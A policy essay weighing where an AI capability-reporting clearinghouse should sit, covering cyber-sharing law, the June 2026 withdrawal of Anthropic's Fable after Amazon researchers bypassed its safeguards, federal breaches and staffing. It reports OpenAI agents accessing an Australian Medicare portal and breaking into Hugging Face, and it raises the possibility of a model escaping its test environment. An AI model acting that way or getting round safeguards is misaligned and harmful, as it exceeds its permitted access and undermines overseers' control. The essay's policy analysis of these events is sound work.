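These figures are weak evidence that companies distrust government, though people who hold that view sometimes use them. They show that a protected channel can decline if nobody maintains it. The DHS inspector general's next review, covering 2023 and 2024, found that CISA had met the Act's requirements but had not finalised its plans for the service, according to HSToday's *OIG*. The inspector general recommended that the agency decide whether to keep the service beyond September 2025. For an AI clearinghouse, the $300,000 that O'Brien and colleagues set aside for outreach may matter as much as a well-drafted immunity clause.

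The Act's protections have also lapsed twice, first for several weeks during the government shutdown, after the Act expired on 30 September 2025, and again for a few days early in 2026, before Congress renewed it retroactively. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. Cybersecurity Dive warned that businesses that had stopped sharing might not resume with another expiry date so close. Neither gives figures, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law, so the lapses don't show what permanent repeal would do.

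The Act is now in force until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but in mid-November The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long extension because he wants it to address free speech.

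The outcome matters for AI. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that several industry associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, "depends on the protections CISA 2015 provides". A flaw an AI model finds in a particular program can count as a cyber threat indicator. But a report that the model is unusually good at finding flaws fits the definition poorly, and a report about pathogens does not fit it at all. Even a permanent extension would therefore leave most capability reports unprotected.

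### The closure of CIPAC

Companies also want to talk to officials in private. From 2006 they could do so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security ran. Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings and open them to the public. The department had exempted CIPAC from these rules, so a power company could describe a weakness in its network without revealing it to potential attackers.

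The department closed CIPAC in March 2025. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, came more than a year later and lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, says industry leaders had counted on those protections when they spoke candidly about vulnerabilities.

It is debatable how much legal protection CIPAC gave. An exemption from open-meeting rules keeps the public out, but it does not by itself stop a regulator at the meeting from acting on what a company says. Executives may have valued the habit of frank conversation as much as any specific legal provision. Weiss also speaks for an industry that would like the protections back. Still, CIPAC's closure shows how easily a department can end an arrangement that companies relied on. A developer deciding whether to trust a new AI office would be sensible to ask whether its protections were in a statute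 or only in a charter.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Events in June 2026 gave AI developers a more direct reason to worry. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had stronger safeguards against such use.

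Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

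The next evening, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Since the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. The shutdown came little more than a day after Jassy's call.

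The two sides disagree about what happened in between. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours on the Friday morning trying to persuade the company. Someone familiar with the government's thinking said it would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously and fixed the problem or paused access.

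A person close to Anthropic said that officials telephoned the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down because of a threat they would not describe. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also gave no details. Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026) reported that the company believed the order resulted from "a misunderstanding".

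Anthropic later tested how much the method had achieved, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line".

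This is strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration was not very dangerous. It is less conclusive about the method, because someone might have pushed the same trick further on a model with Fable's underlying abilities than on an older one. Officials had some reason to treat a hole in Fable's safeguards differently from one in a weaker model's. But they acted before they or Anthropic had established how large the hole was. Neither side has published a record of the calls, so outsiders can't tell whether Amodei rejected a reasonable request or an impossible deadline.

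Amazon gave the government bad news about another company, in which it had a large investment, and the other company was the one that suffered. This suggests that some companies will report problems with other companies' models quite readily, but the episode does not show that a developer would do the same with its own.

Anthropic had already done much of what a voluntary scheme would involve. It had told officials the planned release date several times, and a source close to the company said they had not objected. Government testers had also worked on Fable's safeguards. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that cooperating gives a company little protection. The administration would presumably prefer companies to conclude that a developer will avoid an order if it pauses when someone finds a problem. Both conclusions are plausible, and which one a company draws will depend on how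 much it trusts the officials concerned.

The finding also reached the government through about the worst channel, a phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary. A clearinghouse could have tried Amazon's prompts on older models and told Bessent how much Fable added beyond them. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker much more than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, and was easy to find. The scale is still a draft, but it would make the consequences of a report easier to predict, and that may reassure a nervous company more than a promise of leniency would.

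The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised to give agencies earlier access to important new models, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to send them its reports on malicious users before publication. The government therefore ended up with more information than before, but Anthropic did not provide it quite voluntarily. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

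### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An agency that buys AI has another way to hurt a company. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States, two uses it considered unacceptable. The Pentagon's position was understandable, since the exceptions would let a supplier limit military operations that the law allows.

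When the talks failed, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and called the company a supply chain risk. Herrera and Nolan report that the government had never before applied this label to an American business. The label barred the armed forces from using the models, and defence contractors from using them in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic has challenged it in court.

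This dispute shows how much a company can lose by falling out with a department that is also its customer. It did not start over a capability report, so it is not an example of the government punishing candour. But a developer might still hesitate to send its most damaging findings to such a department, which is an argument against putting the clearinghouse in the Defense Department. The argument is weaker against an agency that buys little AI, although the order to stop using Anthropic's models covered civilian agencies too.

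Anthropic nevertheless kept talking to the government. In April, less than six weeks after the ban, it coordinated the first release of Mythos with national security agencies. It later gave officials a list of 111 organisations that it wanted to grant access to the model, and they approved the list.

That openness also created problems for Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the expanded list still damaged the security agencies' trust, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. If Anthropic had told the government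 nothing about its customers, officials would have had less to object to, at least until they found out another way.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI delayed telling Australia that one of its agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government in that position needs to hear early so that it can check whether the agent has seen anyone's records and block further access.

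A developer can have a good reason to wait before reporting an incident, because engineers have to reconstruct an agent's actions from its logs and their first account may be wrong. It may also wait just to postpone embarrassment, and the government can't tell which from the length of the delay alone. A delay doesn't always mean that the developer is hiding something. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company took about a week to notice that they were responsible.

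One practical answer is to set a short deadline for a provisional report, starting when the company has good reason to suspect an incident, with corrections to follow. The rules should also specify whom the company must tell. An American clearinghouse, whether public or private, would not necessarily pass a report to Australia, and the Australian agency that runs the affected portal is the one able to secure that portal.

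### Companies still hand over their models

The best evidence that companies will report candidly is that developers keep giving CAISI their models to test under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic promised more access, and OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked. A company determined to hide its models' abilities would be very unlikely to do this.

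However, letting the government test a model is different from reporting what the company already knows. The developer can choose which model to submit and when. Testers find only what they look for, and they may have weeks with a model that the company's staff have studied for months. Companies also gain from testing, because government praise for their safeguards reassures customers. Anthropic reports, for example, that CAISI's researchers called Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

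Companies may also feel compelled to cooperate. One person told Axios that the June order had created a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not dare to defy the White House. If so, their continued cooperation shows that they fear refusing, and they may still be afraid to volunteer bad news.

Companies will probably submit to tests and warn the government about hackers and malicious users fairly willingly, but be slowest to report findings that could delay their own launches. This is a guess based on their incentives, since outsiders can't count the reports that companies don't make. Testing reduces the problem because, in the earlier algebra, it raises the chance that the government will discover a capability anyway, which makes staying silent less attractive to the company.

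### What would make reporting safer

An exemption from freedom-of-information requests is the easiest remedy. Agencies may already withhold confidential commercial information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made that exception easier to use. But the agency has to apply it to each request and may have to defend that decision in court. A statute that specifically exempted capability reports would give companies more certainty.

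A 2002 law already goes further for critical infrastructure. If a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security information about infrastructure security and asks for protection, the department must withhold it from the public, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison. A report about a model that can attack power stations might qualify, but one about a model's virology skills probably would not.

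A ban on regulatory use is harder to draft. Hunton says the 2015 Act includes protection against such use, but officials can't forget a report they have read. A regulator that learned of a weak safeguard from the clearinghouse could then use its ordinary powers to ask the company about it. A strict ban would have to keep the report away from the regulator's staff, or make the regulator prove that its evidence came from elsewhere.

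Such a ban should also have limits. Congress can reasonably promise that the government will not fine a company over something it reported, but not that the government will leave a model on sale after learning that it helps people make weapons. Losing a launch is likely to be the greatest harm a developer faces from reporting, so even a well-drafted ban would not remove developers' main fear.

Better procedures could reduce that fear. They could require officials to show the company their evidence, give it a fixed time to respond except in an emergency, choose the narrowest restriction that would work, and review the restriction within days. Such procedures would have given Anthropic a chance to show, before hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable in June, that older models could do the same things, though Fable might still have gone offline.

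Safe harbours protect a company from penalties if it meets certain conditions. The safe harbour for airlines is closer to what an AI company would need than NASA's system for pilots. An airline that discovers it has broken a safety rule can avoid a fine by telling the FAA promptly, before the agency finds out, stopping the violation and fixing its cause.

In 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for several days, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. Two of the agency's inspectors later told Congress, and Southwest paid $7.5 million to settle the case. An AI safe harbour should therefore end if the developer keeps offering the dangerous capability after reporting it, and someone other than the official who handles the company should check whether it has stopped.

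ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a Republican bill to create a board inside CISA to investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not regulate anyone, and its findings could not lead to civil or criminal liability. Such a board would help after an attack but would do little for a developer that has found a dangerous capability before anyone has used it.

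Compulsory reporting discourages companies from withholding what they know, but it may also lead them to look less hard for problems they would have to report. California's SB 53 partly avoids this by requiring regular risk summaries. A federal duty to report should likewise come with a duty to test, and the government should have the power to ask for records when a report looks incomplete.

The 2022 federal law on cyber incidents combines compulsion with protection and could be a model for AI. If a company reports as the law requires, its report is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the company is protected from lawsuits and enforcement based on the report alone. If it does not report, CISA can ask it for the information and, after 72 hours, issue a subpoena. CISA can pass information it obtains by subpoena to regulators and prosecutors. A similar law for AI would make reporting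 legally safer for a company than staying silent.

These remedies depend on the clearinghouse's location to different degrees:

| Remedy | What location changes |
| --- | --- |
| Freedom-of-information exemption | A federal office needs one. A private centre doesn't need it for its own files, but does for copies it sends to agencies. The 2002 protection applies only to information given to Homeland Security. |
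| Ban on regulatory use | Congress can bind any agency, but companies will find the promise easier to believe if the recipient does not regulate, prosecute or buy from them. |
| Safe harbour | Only a public authority can grant one, though it can cover reports to a private centre. |
| Compulsory reporting | A public authority must impose and enforce the duty. A private centre can receive the reports. |

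A private centre also can't remove the government's power over a model. If Amazon had reported the Fable jailbreak to a non-profit, Jassy could still have mentioned it to the White House, and Commerce would still have had its export controls. The centre's main advantage would have been time to check the finding first, which a federal clearinghouse could also provide if officials agreed to wait for its assessment.

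Within government, the choice of host matters more. NASA and the FAA answer to different heads, so the President is the only official above NASA who can order it to hand over a pilot's name. CAISI seems the nearest equivalent to NASA because it does not regulate companies, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary sent the letter that took Fable offline. To give CAISI anything like NASA's independence from the FAA, Congress would have to bar the secretary from seeing a company's report until the clearinghouse had assessed it, or move the clearinghouse to another department.

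## Which location protects the information and keeps the service running

A company that reports a dangerous capability also has to trust the clearinghouse to protect the report from theft. The clearinghouse's catalogue of dangerous models would attract foreign intelligence services, and a criminal could use even a single entry.

Location affects only part of this risk. Developers keep their test results on their own computers, so a spy who wants one company's findings can attack that company. The clearinghouse creates a new target mainly because it combines every company's findings with what the intelligence agencies know.

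### How a classified network keeps people out

Many break-ins start on the internet, where an attacker exploits a flaw in a machine that outsiders can reach, such as the server employees use to log in from home, or signs in remotely with a stolen password. American classified networks largely close off both routes because they run on separate computers with no ordinary internet connection. NSA-approved encryption protects their data when it has to cross shared cables. The terminals are in secure rooms, and users need a clearance. Staff move files between classified and ordinary networks through a controlled transfer point, where software or a person checks for malware on the way in and secrets on the way out.

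These precautions take time. Suppose a developer sends alarming virology results to the clearinghouse's ordinary inbox on a Friday evening. Someone has to check the file and move it to the secure system, and an analyst has to come in to read it because she can't open it at home. An official then has to confirm that her answer reveals nothing secret before the developer can see it. A well-rehearsed team could probably do all this within a day.

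The loss of reach is harder to fix. A DNA synthesis company without a classified terminal can't search the catalogue or join a discussion about it, even when the matter is urgent.

As a compromise, the centre could receive reports and send warnings on an ordinary network, keep the catalogue and the intelligence on a classified one, and promptly delete the copies on the ordinary network. A private office without a facility clearance could do part of this by keeping an unclassified catalogue on computers that are never connected to the internet, but it would probably get less help from the government in spotting foreign spies.

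Isolation can also fail. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East, and the malicious program spread through the Pentagon's unclassified and classified networks. The Pentagon took about 14 months to clean them.

### Three federal breaches

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal data of more than 4 million federal employees and background-check records covering about 21.5 million people, according to SecurityWeek's *Leadership, Not Technology, Blamed for Huge OPM Breach* (2016). OPM had started logging traffic in and out of the system that handled clearance applications only in March 2014, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Investigators therefore had little record of what earlier intruders had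 taken.

The OPM systems were unclassified, although the people described in them often had access to secrets. From a single application form, a foreign spy would have learned about one person's debts, relatives and past drug use. With millions of forms, the spy could work out whom to recruit or blackmail, so the collection was far more sensitive than any one form. A catalogue of capability reports would likewise be far more sensitive than any one report.

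The breach of CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool in January 2024 is an even closer parallel. Chemical plants used this system to tell the government which dangerous substances they held and how they guarded them. A hacker got into a device that provided remote access to the system and returned several times over two days. The *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* states that CISA found no evidence that data had left the system. But according to the notice that the Department of Homeland Security sent to Congress, which Senator Grassley (2025) later released, the "antiquated" system gave investigators so little visibility that CISA could not rule out access or theft with much confidence. The personal details of 506,191 people were at risk, though CISA had encrypted the data.

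This system was unclassified too. The department's *Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) Authorized User Training* describes the category that covers plants' weaknesses as "Sensitive But Unclassified". Congress had let the chemical security programme lapse in July 2023, six months before the break-in. The service had largely stopped, but the information companies had supplied could still be stolen. A law creating an AI clearinghouse should specify what happens to its files if the office closes.

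The same hackers compromised the CISA Gateway, which DHS (2019) describes as a central repository for sharing infrastructure data among agencies. The 2002 law that protects companies' infrastructure information from disclosure covered some of the repository's contents, but that legal protection does not prevent hacking.

The third breach affected the Homeland Security Information Network, which federal, state and private users share. TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (2026) reports that warnings began by 15 May 2026. Analysts dismissed them twice, and the Department of Homeland Security declared a breach only on 4 June. By then the intruders had installed hidden ways back in, stolen files of login credentials and deleted logs. Cyber Daily's *DHS confirms cyber incident on information-sharing platform* (2026) reports that the department said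 the system was unclassified and that it had no sign of damage to classified networks. In 2023, a programming error in the same network exposed restricted intelligence to unauthorised users for two months, Security Magazine reports.

These cases are good evidence against keeping the catalogue on an ordinary federal network, but we can learn little from them about a classified one, where an attacker could not have reached the remote-access device from the internet. Classified networks probably look safer in the public record than they are, because the government can keep breaches of them secret.

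### Breaches at AI developers

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, an ordinary commercial system with nothing classified on it. The hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff that April. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government. A newspaper report made the breach public in July 2024.

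The attack by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 also affected ordinary commercial systems, first at Hugging Face and then inside OpenAI. It suggests that any host that tests models as well as reading reports about them should keep its catalogue on separate computers from the tests. Otherwise, a model that escapes its test environment could find a list of what other models can do.

Federal agencies have to tell Congress about major incidents, so the fact that the best-known breaches happened in government does not show that private bodies are more secure. A private clearinghouse would have no general duty to report a breach unless personal data or a contract was involved, and OpenAI kept its 2023 breach quiet for more than a year. The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have disclosed a breach, but it has existed only since 2023 and would have little reason to publicise one.

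### Insiders

A separate network doesn't stop authorised users from leaking what is on it. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a classified network. Manning had access to them partly because agencies had begun sharing files more widely after the September 11 attacks. After the leak became public, the State Department cut off the military network's access to its cable database.

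The CIA's loss of its hacking tools is the closest parallel to the theft of a capability catalogue. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the tools from an isolated classified network in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing them the next year. Like Manning, he was an American citizen with a clearance. A CIA review found that users had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. It also concluded that if the tools had gone to a hostile state instead of WikiLeaks, the CIA might still have been unaware of the theft.

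Companies also lose secrets to insiders. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutors said he had uploaded hundreds of files to a personal account, and that a colleague had scanned his badge at the office door while he was in China.

Government has some advantages in guarding against insider threats. It can require polygraph tests, which federal law bars most private employers from using, though the tests' accuracy is disputed. It can also check people's finances and foreign contacts in more depth. Staff with clearances at a private centre would go through much of the same vetting. The private centre's particular weakness would be staff on loan from AI companies, who might return to their employers knowing how well a rival's next model performs.

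The number of people with access probably matters more than who employs them. Suppose each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the catalogue in a given year, a rate invented for illustration. An office of 15 would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of a leak, and a group of 1,000 would have about a 63 per cent chance. The office should therefore share individual warnings widely but the catalogue with almost nobody. It could also require two people to approve any bulk copying, which might have stopped Schulte.

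### Cuts and rehiring at CISA

A host needs staff to read the reports as well as a secure office. CISA, one of the four hosts that O'Brien and colleagues consider, lost about a third of its staff after January 2025. Utility Dive reported a year later that at least 998 people had quit or been laid off or transferred. CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, said at the time that "we have the staff that we need."

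The government soon changed its mind. In March 2026 CISA's next acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw (2026). In June the Homeland Security Secretary said the agency probably needed about 600 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. But the White House's proposed 2027 budget would cut up to 766 more posts by Axios' count, or nearly 900 by Walkinshaw's.

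By 25 November CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire more than 400 others, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. If they all arrive and nobody else leaves, the agency will have replaced about 600 of the nearly 1,000 people it lost. It has also had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025.

Staff losses in particular subjects can be much worse than the average. *Trump Picks Palantir's Security Chief To Run CISA* (Evans, 2026) reports that GAO found CISA's staff working on the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52. The lapse of the chemical security programme probably explains part of that drop. If a clearinghouse of 15 lost a third of its people, the remaining ten might include no one who understood pathogens.

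The cuts seem to have had a political motive. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with President Trump's thinking, who said Trump associates CISA with Chris Krebs, the director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. This is one anonymous account. But an AI clearinghouse could face similar cuts, because it would often have to tell a president things he did not want to hear.

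Even an office the president supports can lose staff during a budget dispute. When the government shut down in October 2025, the Department of Homeland Security planned to keep only about a third of CISA's employees at work. The department also laid off about 176 people during the shutdown, many of them apparently at CISA, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). Congress could reduce this risk for a clearinghouse by funding it several years ahead or by legally requiring its staff to work through shutdowns.

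### Private bodies that live on federal money

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) warns state and local governments about cyberattacks. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs it, and federal money had supported it since 2005. In March 2025 CISA announced a $10 million cut. According to CBN's *Defunding Local Cyber Defense Network Sparks National Security Warnings*, about $27 million more was due to run out that September. The government did not renew that funding.

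The centre survived by charging for a service that had been free. Its membership fell by about 70 per cent, from 18,574 on the day the funding ended to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Of the remaining members, 2,895 belonged only because 15 states had paid for all their local bodies. The Center for Internet Security had also subsidised the service with about $1 million a month of its own money in 2025. It cut staff and automated some of their work, so new members now get an online tour instead of a welcome from a person.

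The centre's ability to gather information seems to have suffered less. It still collects data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 sensors that detect intrusions, both slightly fewer than before. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* calls the effect on its threat intelligence "minimal overall". The organisation is trying to sell memberships, so its assessment should be read with some caution, but the data it reports is consistent with that assessment.

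Many of the members that left could not afford the fee, though Kentucky decided that the service was not worth the money. An AI clearinghouse would face a similar problem if it charged for its warnings, because a small DNA synthesis company might decide to go without the warnings. The developers could easily pay instead. The proposed $8 million budget, split equally among the Frontier Model Forum's six members, would cost each about $1.3 million a year. But a member could then stop paying if it disliked a warning.

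The public catalogue of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), came even closer to stopping. Companies around the world use its numbers to make sure they are talking about the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, manages the catalogue with money from CISA. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but that it would add no new flaws after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025).

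CISA extended the contract that night, hours before it ran out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension lasted only 11 months. Some members of the catalogue's board started a separate non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to make the programme less dependent on one government. The risk of a funding lapse has since receded. CSO (2026) reports that the board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, cites unnamed sources who said the money appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget.

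Both bodies were private, yet federal decisions put them in trouble within weeks of each other. Moving a clearinghouse out of government would therefore do little for its stability if the government kept funding it. However, the state and local centre had other customers to turn to, which a federal office would not have.

A compulsory fee on developers would be steadier than annual federal grants or voluntary subscriptions. Charges to utilities already fund the Electricity ISAC in roughly this way. Congress could use such a fee to fund a government office too, but that would not protect the office from a hostile administration. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, yet the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff in 2025.

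### Paying for expertise

The ordinary federal pay scale stops at $197,200 in 2026. O'Brien and colleagues budget much more than that per staff member, even after benefits, but the office could not pay salaries above the cap without special pay authority. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising research jobs with base salaries of roughly $300,000 to more than $400,000. OpenAI also paid employees in stock, which The Wall Street Journal calculated averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year.

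A non-profit clearinghouse could not match this either, because it would have no shares to offer. But it could pay more than the federal scale and let people start sooner. In September 2026, about 250 of CISA's prospective recruits were waiting for a clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

Some good people will accept less money for public work. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, well below what the leading developers pay. In the United States, MeriTalk reports that the government's Tech Force programme hired nearly 500 engineers from the private sector in less than a year. This is encouraging, but building government software requires different skills from judging whether a model can help design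 a pathogen.

Borrowing staff would avoid much of the pay gap, because their usual employer can keep paying them. The main federal law on such exchanges covers universities, certain non-profits and federally funded research centres, but not AI companies. Some agencies have separate powers to borrow staff from companies, but a criminal conflict-of-interest law bars those staff, like other federal staff, from working on matters that affect their employer's finances. A researcher on loan from Google could not assess a report about a Google model, and perhaps not one about a close competitor's model. Since most reports would come from five to ten companies, that researcher might have few reports to assess.

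A private centre could write looser rules for borrowed staff, but its members would have good reason to object if a rival's employee read their results. Either kind of centre would do better to borrow staff from universities, national laboratories and independent testing groups such as METR. Company staff could still help design tests and reporting forms without seeing anyone's results.

### Evidence that would decide it

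The best test of security would be to hire the same team of professional hackers to attack a government clearinghouse and a private one, each holding a fictional catalogue. Auditors could publish how long each office took to notice the intruders and what the intruders reached, without publishing their methods. At least 20 days passed between the first warnings on the Homeland Security Information Network and the declaration of a breach. If a private office detected the same attack within a day and the federal one took weeks, that would argue strongly against a government location, unless the federal catalogue was on a classified network that the attackers could not enter.

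To show how reliably it keeps its service running, each existing body could publish the number of days its service was interrupted, its share of unfilled posts, how long its specialists stay, and how long it takes to send a first warning after receiving an urgent report. Some figures for CISA may appear soon. Walkinshaw and other House Democrats have asked GAO to examine how the staff cuts affected the agency's programmes and the infrastructure companies that rely on them. CISA's new strategy also requires a plan for measuring results within 180 days and a progress report within a year, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA* (2026). The plan is due in late April 2027 and the report in late October 2027. The Frontier Model Forum could publish its own response times sooner, without naming the companies involved.
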